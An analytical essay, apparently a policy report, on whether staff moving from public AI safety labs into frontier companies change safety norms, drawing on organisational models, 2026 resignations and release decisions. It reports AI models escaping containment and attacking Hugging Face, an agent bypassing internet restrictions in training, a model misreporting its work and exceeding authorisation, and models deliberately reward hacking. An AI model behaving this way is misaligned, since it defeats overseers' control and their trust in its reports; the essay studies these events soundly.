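Monica Higgins's *Career Imprints* describes a rare case of one company's alumni shaping an entire industry. Former managers from Baxter, an American maker of medical supplies, were on the senior teams of nearly a quarter of the biotechnology companies that went public between 1979 and 1996. Larger and more prestigious firms, such as Merck, produced fewer biotechnology leaders.

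Higgins argues that Baxter recruited ambitious business graduates and soon sent them to run whole operations, often abroad, with little help from headquarters. They learned to manage with few resources and in uncertain conditions, which prepared them well for a start-up. They also knew and recommended one another. Higgins used interviews as well as career records, so she could describe the process in some detail.

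The case is weaker as evidence about safety culture. Baxter was a private company, and its alumni spread a way of doing business. Higgins also chose Baxter because its alumni had succeeded, and the ambitious people Baxter selected might have done well after starting almost anywhere. Most importantly, they became founders and chief executives of young companies with few established ways of working. OpenAI already had thousands of staff and established ways of working when Korbak and Matthews joined from the UK institute. The closest equivalents among the known alumni of the public labs are the founders of Resolution, who have chosen to work outside the frontier AI companies.

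### Which of these conditions exist in AI

Banks and nuclear plants answer to regulators that can fine them or close them down. The European Union has legal powers over general-purpose AI, but neither public lab enforces that law, so a frontier company is under less pressure than a bank to hire someone who can satisfy its examiners. Testers at the labs are also less tempted to favour a future employer, because they have no licences or patents to grant. But companies give the labs access voluntarily, so the labs' managers have a reason to stay on good terms with them even if none of their staff wants a job there.

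Frontier companies have had serious incidents, and AISI has had one too, but the companies have not set up anything like the nuclear industry's INPO, with inspectors who visit each company and grade it in front of its rivals. Fear of an accident may not be enough to make them do so. American power companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so a manager could help a distant plant without losing customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell similar products to the same buyers and guard their methods closely. An accident at one company could bring harsh new laws for all of them, which would give them a common interest in preventing it, but the others could also gain that company's customers.

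The nuclear veterans also had a settled idea of how to run a reactor, built up over decades at sea. AI testers have no agreed rule for how long to keep trying to elicit a model's capabilities, how much a model's awareness of being tested should count against a good result, or what score should delay a release. Alumni therefore have more room to influence a company, since they may write its first serious standard, but the company can also ignore them more easily.

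Even with agreed standards, companies and regulators could mistake compliance for safety. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, found that this had happened in the nuclear industry because the rules had become so voluminous and complex. Former testers would be an obvious choice to write the rules for AI evaluations, and if the schooling hypothesis is right, they would profit from making those rules hard for others to follow.

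## Whether newcomers change an AI company or are changed by it

An alumnus who joins OpenAI finds colleagues who already have a view of how much testing is enough. The alumnus may accept that view, the company may adopt some of the alumnus's habits, or they may disagree until the alumnus leaves. Nobody has measured which of these happens with alumni of public labs. Researchers have modelled the question for organisations in general, run experiments on small groups and studied company staff records. The events of 2026 also give some idea of how much influence safety staff have at OpenAI and Anthropic.

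### Two models of influence

Harrison and Carroll built a computer model of how a culture passes from older staff to newer ones, first published in *Keeping the Faith* (1991) and later expanded into a book. The model has three components: hiring, socialisation and turnover. Each employee has a score for how fully they share the culture that management wants. Recruits arrive with different scores, managers and colleagues pull those scores towards their own standards, and people who fit in badly are more likely to leave.

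Hiring, socialisation and turnover can all work against an alumnus with unusual views. The company may prefer applicants who already fit its culture, the job changes many of the people hired, and those who don't change tend to leave. A culture can therefore outlast most of the people who created it. Harrison and Carroll's simulated organisations generally settled into a stable culture even when they grew fast or lost many staff, so the rapid growth of frontier companies doesn't necessarily make their cultures easy to change.

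Newcomers play a more useful part in March's (1991) model of how organisations acquire knowledge, from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. The model organisation has 50 members and a "code", which stands for its procedures, rules and shared beliefs. There are 30 facts about the world, each with a value of 1 or −1. For each fact, every member starts with a random belief or none, and the code starts blank.

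In each period, members and code influence one another. Where a member disagrees with the code, the member adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁, the speed of socialisation. The code in turn moves towards the majority view among members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own. Suppose that in this better-informed group, *k* more people disagree with the code on some fact than agree with it. The chance that the code changes is then

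1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ

where *p*₂ is how readily the code learns. If *p*₂ is 0.5, a majority of one changes the code half the time, and a majority of three changes it 87.5% of the time.

March found that the organisation ended up with the most knowledge when its code was updated quickly and members were slow to conform to it. The code can be improved only by drawing on people who still disagree with it. Recruits who conform within weeks give up their correct beliefs along with their mistaken ones, before anyone has written the correct ones into a procedure. At the same average speed, a mix of fast and slow conformers also did better than a group who all conformed at the same rate. But the slow conformers supplied most of the new knowledge while the fast ones got most of the benefit, so individuals had little reason to conform slowly.

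Turnover can make up for fast socialisation. When members conformed quickly, a moderate flow of new people improved the code because their beliefs differed from it and were occasionally better, even though the average recruit knew less than the person they replaced. In a version where facts changed over time, an organisation with no turnover eventually knew no more than it would have by guessing, while one that replaced about 10% of its members each period stayed moderately well informed. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, also reports that low levels of turnover are beneficial and reduce the harm from rapid socialisation.

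March's result is encouraging for supporters of alumni moving into companies, particularly in a field that changes as fast as AI. But his recruits had random beliefs, and he warns that turnover would bring in far fewer new ideas if the organisation chose people who already agreed with its code. Two public lab researchers are known to have joined OpenAI, which hired both to do work it was already doing.

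March's model also leaves out money and rank, and it assumes that the organisation can tell who knows better. The norm that a failed test should delay a release depends partly on the factual belief that the test detects a real danger, and partly on giving avoidance of that danger priority over an earlier release. A company could learn the fact from an alumnus, as in March's model, and still decline to wait. Harrison and Carroll's model is a better guide to whether the company would adopt the priority, and in that model a lone newcomer is less likely to change the organisation.

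### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a score from 0 to 1 measured how strongly someone holds the norm that a failed test should delay a release. A recruit from a public lab scores 0.9 and everyone else at the company averages 0.4. Each year, the gap between the recruit and the others closes by 30%. After *t* years the recruit's score is

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7ᵗ

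which comes to about 0.57 after three years. By then the recruit has lost about two-thirds of what made them different.

The table compares such recruits when they make up 1% of a whole company and when five of them make up a quarter of a 20-person team. Their colleagues stay at 0.4 throughout.

| Years since joining | Recruit's score | Rise in company mean (recruits are 1%) | Rise in team mean (recruits are 5 of 20) |
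|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.0050 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.0035 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.0025 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.0017 | 0.043 |

Even 1% is generous. Tomek Korbak and Ollie Matthews would be 0.04% of a company of 5,000, enough to raise its mean by 0.0002.

Adaptation would limit the effect of steady hiring. If alumni filled 1% of the company's jobs every year for ten years, they would hold 10% of its jobs by the end. But most would have adapted by then, so the mean would have risen by only about 0.016, compared with 0.05 if none had adapted.

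The results change if colleagues' scores move too. Suppose that in the 20-person team, the recruits' scores fall each year by 30% of the remaining gap and their colleagues' scores rise by 10% of it. After three years the recruits score about 0.61 and their colleagues about 0.50. The team's mean is still 0.525, because each recruit has moved three times as far as each colleague but there are three times as many colleagues. An interviewer who met only the recruits would conclude that the company had changed them, and would miss that they had also raised their colleagues' scores.

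A mean also gives little information about who makes decisions. One person who can stop a release matters more than a rise of 0.005 in the mean, and a team with an excellent safety culture may have no say over releases. Paul Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could matter more than a dozen alumni in ordinary research jobs.

### How groups treat people who have just joined

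Some behaviour converges much faster than 30% a year. *Large-Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (2023) followed new employees' communications for their first 24 weeks. At first they communicated with fewer colleagues than established staff did, less intensively, and had less varied connections, but these differences shrank over time. The data concern who talks to whom, so they can't show whether anyone's priorities changed. A wider network might even help an alumnus persuade colleagues.

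Research on attitudes is less encouraging. *Minority Influence in Organizations* summarises earlier work as showing that newcomers quickly adapt to a group's norms and values and side with its majority. *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge* (Kane and Rink, 2016) cites a review of 50 years of studies, which found that groups seldom use what newcomers know, even when it would help the group reach its goals. Group members tend to see a newcomer as an outsider and want to accept the person before taking their advice.

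Kane and Rink tested how newcomers might overcome this. In one experiment, 118 American undergraduates imagined working in a team at a medical device company. A newcomer, who was joining either permanently or temporarily, said either that "we should" or that "you should" do things another way. Permanent newcomers won more acceptance by saying "we", and acceptance made participants more willing to use their idea. Temporary newcomers gained no such benefit from saying "we", and participants' willingness to use their idea didn't depend on accepting them. The other experiment examined the same process in groups that actually worked together.

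An alumnus who keeps telling colleagues at OpenAI how "we" did things at the institute could easily make a bad impression. To have any influence, a permanent recruit may need to sound like a member of the company while still disagreeing with it, which is hard to keep up for years. A secondment from a public lab might avoid this problem, since colleagues could judge the secondee's testing methods without first deciding whether he or she belonged. But the secondment might end before anyone had to choose between following the new norm and meeting a release date. Undergraduates who read about an imaginary team also had nothing to lose by agreeing, unlike managers who would have to postpone a product.

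Groups are more receptive to newcomers after they have done badly. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) notes that evidence of individuals changing the groups they join is limited, but cites a small experiment in which newcomers were particularly influential after their team had failed at a task. Kane and Rink add that groups also learn from newcomers when an idea's merits are obvious. If failure has the same effect at AI companies, an alumnus might achieve more in the month after a serious incident than in several quiet years before it.

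### Committed minorities

A larger number of newcomers may change a group even if one is unlikely to. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random and each typed a name for a face on the screen. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always typed a different one.

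Where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. Where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

If the result applied to safety norms at all, alumni could hope to change the norms of a team but not those of a whole company. Five recruits would be just enough to reach 25% of a team of 20, but reaching 25% of a company of 5,000 would take 1,250 people, more than ten times the technical staff of the UK institute.

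There are several reasons to doubt that the experiment's result applies to AI companies. The confederates were following instructions and never wavered, whereas the recruits in the invented example lose much of their commitment within three years. Everyone in the experiment had equal power, unlike employees of a company. People lose nothing by changing their name for a face once others are using the new one, but a delayed release costs a company money even if all its staff agree to the delay. Centola and colleagues also say that the 25% figure is not universal. When they adjusted their theoretical model for people biased towards the existing convention, a slightly larger minority could still succeed, but the model simulated habit rather than commercial interest.

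In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola points out that a minority of 24% sees very little effect, cannot tell how close it is and may give up. A group of alumni who had changed nothing might therefore be closer to success than they thought. But this reasoning could excuse any failure, so supporters who rely on it should say in advance how many alumni a team needs, and accept the result if a team reaches that number and nothing changes.

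Evidence from a real company shows a similar range of effects. Columbia Business School describes a study by Wei Cai that used performance assessments and eight years of hiring records from a firm with nearly 20,000 employees in more than 200 offices. The firm had begun to select recruits for particular values. Across the firm, these recruits had no statistically significant effect on existing staff. In offices where they made up 20% to 40% of employees, however, the performance of existing staff improved significantly. The effect was greater in small offices, among staff who had not been there long, and where the firm had chosen senior managers in the same way.

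Management hired Cai's recruits for values it wanted to spread, an advantage that alumni may lack. An alumnus who asks for a costly delay may be promoting a value that management resists in practice despite praising it publicly. The study also measured performance, which can improve without any change in what people believe. Its findings on small offices and senior managers are probably more useful to a public lab than the exact percentages. They suggest that one alumnus leading a small testing team could do more than several spread across a large company.

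### Resignations from Anthropic and OpenAI

The reports on the main events of 2026 do not say that any alumni of public labs were involved. The reports name company researchers and managers, whose experience shows what an alumnus might face.

Mrinank Sharma led Safeguards Research at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. Scripps News reports that he wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" and suggested it had become difficult to ensure that the organisation's principles guided its actions. Scripps News doesn't identify any decision he had opposed or say whether he could have delayed a release. He had a senior title at a company that presents itself as putting safety first, so his complaint can't be explained by his being an unknown junior newcomer.

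Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in The New York Times the same week. She objected to the company exploring advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could create incentives to manipulate users, and wrote that the company's principles might already have begun to erode. Her case also concerns commercial pressure, but over a product's business model rather than a test result.

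In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as insincere. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure on Amodei, but an appeal to a whole industry probably took more than a few days to prepare.

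Employees had also raised concerns about the pace of development in a letter in July 2026. The letter came before Amodei's appeal, but that alone doesn't show it influenced him or anyone else. A letter can show managers and colleagues how many people share a concern, but it doesn't give the signatories a vote on training or release.

Public resignations are a biased sample, because people who win an argument inside a company rarely announce it. Resignations also change who is left. Suppose that in the invented 20-person team, two of the five recruits had kept their score of 0.9 while three had fallen to 0.5, with everyone else at 0.4. The team's mean would be 0.465. If the two who stayed at 0.9 then resigned and the company replaced them with people at 0.4, the mean would drop to 0.415 without anyone changing their mind. Harrison and Carroll describe this kind of turnover. A later survey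 of alumni still at the company would reach only the three who had adapted, and so would overstate the effect of socialisation.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

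The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* criticizes the change as the removal of a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and as part of a pattern in which companies weaken their promises as profits grow. It gives Anthropic's main justification as well, which is that other developers would not stop, so Anthropic would fall behind by keeping stricter rules alone and do little to reduce the overall risk. The newsletter argues in response that each company's looser rules speed up development and give the others a reason to loosen theirs.

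Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out, proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. If Anthropic followed that procedure, ordinary safety researchers had no vote, though executives may well have asked for their advice. Sharma had resigned earlier in the month, but Scripps News does not connect his departure with the policy.

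This is the best example for those who doubt that staff can protect a norm when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over concerns about its governance, the company employed many people who cared about safety, and the norm was written down. Joe Carlsmith had doubted beforehand that Anthropic would do the right thing at crippling commercial cost. A few former testers from public institutions would hardly have had more influence than the people already there.

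But the change doesn't prove that safety staff lost an argument, since some may have agreed that a pause by one company would achieve little. A cautious person can hold that view, and Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace. A company that wanted to avoid restraint altogether could also make that appeal, confident that its rivals would refuse. If most competitors agreed to slow down, Anthropic's decision whether to join them would help show which explanation is right.

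### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 after a serious failure. In July, two of its models escaped containment, got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks.

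In a further pause in September, OpenAI temporarily halted training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got round restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

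It is unclear from these accounts which OpenAI executives ordered the two pauses, or whether safety staff could have ordered them. The company acted after something had gone wrong, which fits the finding that groups listen more after a failure, but managers might also have reacted to the incidents without any persuasion from their staff. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had extra safeguards in place. If an employee outside the training teams had to confirm this, that person would have real power over capabilities work, but OpenAI has not named anyone with that authority.

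The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows more clearly what safety staff contributed. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October, because it had not met the bar for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond what they had authorised.

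Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which draws on Jain's interview with The Wall Street Journal, also describes a trade-off: a model has to stay within its limits without becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models and better at finishing demanding tasks without help. The company gave up this more capable product because of test results, and supporters hope alumni will strengthen that kind of norm. It made the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

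Safety staff must have had some influence, since the company cited safety as its reason and used the head of its safety staff as its spokesperson, but how much is less clear. Reporter.gr says only that "the company" decided, and neither Rai nor Free Press Journal names who made the final choice. Jain may have had a veto, or may have given advice that senior executives accepted for their own reasons.

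They had several such reasons. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions would annoy paying customers as well as worry safety researchers. Another incident after the summer's could have brought tougher regulation. The commercial loss was also limited, because OpenAI had added two other models to its GPT-6 range the week before and said more were coming soon. A better test of the norm would be a model that users liked but that failed a safety evaluation for a danger they would never notice, such as a greater ability to help with biological weapons.

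Withholding a model from the public also does not determine what happens to it inside the company. Israel National News quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe in both settings but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. The Hugging Face attack came from models that had escaped during the company's own work, so a test just before release would have been too late to prevent it.

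Korbak and Matthews both work on problems close to those that led to these decisions, but no report links either of them to the pauses or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could have made the same decisions if neither had joined.

### Safety staff who change companies

Safety staff who are unhappy at one AI company can move to another. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team called Model Policy and led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She reports to Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI until he left in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken a back seat to new products. OpenAI also hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic.

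These moves give safety researchers some bargaining power. A company that ignores them may lose them to a competitor, which gains their knowledge and some good publicity. An alumnus of a public lab could also threaten to make such a move without giving up a career in industry. The threat is weaker if the people who make release decisions regard safety staff as easy to replace, or are glad to see their critics go.

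The effect on norms depends on where people end up. If cautious staff gather at one company, they may become a large enough minority to change its norms, at least within a team, as Centola's experiment and Cai's study suggest. The company they leave then has fewer cautious staff, and those who remain in safety roles find it harder to win an argument. But in March's model, a company learns little from recruits who already agree with it. An alumnus might therefore teach a company more by joining one with fewer like-minded colleagues, but would probably adapt to its norms faster there, or leave sooner.

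## Whether safety skills also speed up capabilities

Alumni can change a company through their ordinary work, even if they never win an argument about a release. Critics worry that this work makes models more capable, because many of a tester's skills are dual-use, serving both safety and capabilities work. None of the known alumni has publicly taken up capabilities work, so the evidence comes from the skills themselves and from how companies used earlier safety research.

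### One practice network, two uses

Testers use a practice network to measure how many steps of a 32-step attack a model can complete. The network consists of simulated computers, tools that let the model act on them, and a program that awards a point for each completed step. A tester runs the model perhaps ten times, reads the scores and writes a report, without changing the model.

A company could use all three parts for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The network can stay as it is, and the only difference is that the scores go to the training program instead of into a report.

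Partial credit makes the test more useful for training. Many RL methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences in score. Suppose a model completes the whole attack once in a thousand attempts. If only complete success counts, about 1.6% of batches of 16 attempts will contain a success. In the other batches, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. With a point for each step, one attempt may reach step 4 and another step 9, and training can reinforce the better one. Testers award partial credit to measure how close a model is to a dangerous ability, but training on those scores could help the model acquire it.

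Turning the test into good training material still takes a lot of work. One network is enough for a measurement, but a model trained on it alone might memorise its layout and passwords, so the company needs many variants. It also needs a range of difficulty, since a model learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails. Thousands of copies must run at once and reset themselves, and the scoring must work without a person checking each result.

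The scoring program also has to be much harder to fool in training than in testing. Suppose it gives full marks to any model that creates a file with a certain name. A tester who reads ten transcripts will probably notice. In training, a model that happens to create the file earns a high reward, does it more often, and may learn to create the file instead of carrying out the attack. This is called reward hacking, and NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that even a conscientious builder can easily create a task that a model can pass only by cheating. Recent models often work out how a task is scored and cheat on purpose, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*.

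OpenAI advertises for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* to measure what models can do and build RL environments to push them further. People in this role have built MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, and PaperBench, a test of whether a model can reproduce research papers. The role belongs to a team that OpenAI describes as the place "where new model capabilities get made". In February 2026, OpenAI had advertised it as part of a separate team that helped steer training, safety and launch decisions. OpenAI also advertises for people who can build evaluations from customers' work and turn the failures they observe into training data.

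The first post pays at least $205,000 plus shares, slightly more than the top salary on the UK institute's scale. So a public lab researcher who builds tasks for AI agents could move into well-paid capabilities work.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that became commercially valuable. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers the second rates highly.

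Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving worked on RLHF at OpenAI before either joined a public lab. Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply it to language models, and Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. They saw RLHF as a first step towards more ambitious methods such as debate. OpenAI later used it in its products, most famously ChatGPT.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work by arguing that researchers learn more from building a basic solution and watching it fail than from speculating about it, and that more ambitious methods need much of the same machinery. He thought the effect on capabilities was small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and safety researchers were a small group who weren't trying to speed up AI. In a footnote added later,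 he guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more weight to ChatGPT's conversational format, its easy access and the public's failure to notice earlier progress. Christiano thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

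Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than about the causes. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by a week or two. Habryka thought this money would speed up progress three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence.

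Habryka later pointed to "Sydney", a chatbot Microsoft had released in its Bing search engine, which he considered commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would mean the simpler methods were poor substitutes. But he was guessing about Microsoft's training from outside the company. The other figures are also guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work.

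Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, matters a great deal. That is a good answer, but it also applies to capabilities, so the value of the work depends on whether safety or capabilities gained more from the head start.

Alumni are only partly comparable to the pioneers of RLHF. The pioneers introduced the technique when few people were working on it, whereas a tester who joins OpenAI now will find it well established there. The closer parallel is a researcher who takes a new method from a public lab to a company, which might then find a commercial use for it that its inventor had not foreseen.

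### Safety progress relative to capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging safety research by whether it improves safety more than general capabilities. Suppose one technique raises a model's safety score by ten points and leaves its capability unchanged, while another raises both by ten. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer the first, because a more capable model can avoid some accidents but can also do more damage. They call the unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality" and ask researchers to measure it alongside the gain in safety.

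Their main example of good research is anomaly detection, which identifies inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some techniques improve it without making the model more accurate. They are more critical of training models on users' preferences, which RLHF often does. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them also tends to make it smarter.

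Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities in order to study future dangers. They say that many neglected problems can be studied without advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can use whatever capabilities the rest of the field develops. Christiano's defence of RLHF is vulnerable to this objection. If others were going to build RLHF soon, safety researchers could have waited and studied those systems. He could reply that waiting would have left them less time for harder problems, but it would also have delayed the companies.

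The comparison works better for techniques than for careers, because an alumnus's research may help the company release a model sooner without changing the model's capability scores.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the co-authors. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put every column on the same scale. They then found the first principal component, *PC*₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Model *i*'s capability score is

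(*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hardly distinct from them. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

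| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
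| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −86.0% |

Ren and colleagues examined safety benchmarks and found that scores on around half of them closely tracked a model's capability or the computing power used to train it. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its better scores as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with the accuracy of chat models, while another, root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. If *c* is the model's confidence and *P*(*c*) is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is the average of

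(*P*(*c*) − *c*)² + *P*(*c*)(1 − *P*(*c*))

where lower is better. The left-hand term is the error in the model's confidence. The other term shrinks to zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy, so a model can improve its Brier score without becoming any better at recognising when it might be wrong.

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, are central to the public labs' work, and their low correlation suggests that resistance to them isn't just a product of general capability. The cyberattack result is harder to interpret because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores on that test, so that dangerous knowledge lowers them. Without the reversal, the correlation would be +86%, higher than for most other benchmarks in the table. Companies can't easily use such a test for safetywashing, but people who design tests of dangerous ability are, in effect, designing capability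 tests.

These correlations are calculated across finished models, so they cannot show how making a particular model safer affects its capability. A high correlation may also mean only that a problem will shrink as models improve, in which case alumni could do more good elsewhere.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Capability, measured by two tests of knowledge, had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer service tasks but only +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. After they added newer models, the last two correlations became +0.34 and −0.16, but the margins of error were too wide to show a real change.

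This supports Ren and colleagues' advice to measure the link with capability instead of assuming it, but the measurements can be unstable. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. If a share *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 score, the benchmark's main measure, of

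2*π* / (1 + *π*)

On R-Judge, where *π* is 0.527, this comes to 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that actually assessed safety. An experienced tester should catch such a loophole, and a company that trained a model on this metric would badly need that skill.

The largest correlation between safety measures in the study was between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a set of jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT. It was +0.72 after adjusting for capability. Alexandra Souly, of the UK institute's red team, co-authored both tests. Some agreement is expected because both measure compliance with harmful requests, but they do seem to measure something that the knowledge tests miss. The result comes from 19 models, each run once.

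*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also concludes that capability and safety only partly improve together. It reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would have predicted. This result comes from a deliberate change to the models, so it supports the claim that safety can advance faster than capability better than a correlation would.

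### Safer models that sell better

Much safety work also improves the product. An agent that stays within its instructions does less harm and attracts more customers, and supporters of this work don't see the extra sales as a problem. Critics reply that the revenue pays for the next, more dangerous model and pushes competitors to move faster.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the model, which had exceeded its authority and misreported its work. If an alumnus had fixed both faults, users would have been safer, but OpenAI could also have released a more capable model on schedule. Such a fix mainly prevents harm if the company would otherwise release the faulty model, and mainly brings the release forward if the company would otherwise hold the model back, as OpenAI did.

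Christiano thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by leaving it unhelpful. He compares this to opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn people against taxation. He also expects delay to be partly self-defeating, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then invest faster once they realised their mistake. A commenter on his post was less confident that advancing quickly would help safety research, since more capable AI would be just as useful to reckless developers.

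Applied consistently, the commercial objection would count against nearly all safety work that a company needs before a release. It is more persuasive when the work removes an obstacle to training or release that the company's existing staff could not have removed.

### Which skills carry the most risk

By that standard, a skill is riskiest when it contributes directly to training and is in short supply at the company. No study has measured this risk, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and on reports about how companies train models.

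| Skill | Contribution to capabilities | Supply at companies | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building agent tools and task environments | Direct | Large, but demand is larger | Highest |
| Detecting when a model games its score | Direct | Probably short | High |
| Designing hard tests | Depends on the subject | Good, except in specialist fields | Medium |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | Direct for products, less so for training | Good | Medium |
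| Studying model internals | Mostly indirect | Fairly good | Fairly low |
| Testing safeguards | Indirect | Fairly good | Lowest |

AI companies depend heavily on task environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) argues that major capability gains now come from putting more computing power into reinforcement learning. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments, and found that it was hard to produce more tasks without losing quality. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. With that much money, a company can find plenty of builders, so one alumnus will add little to the number of tasks, though an unusually careful one could still improve the tasks' quality.

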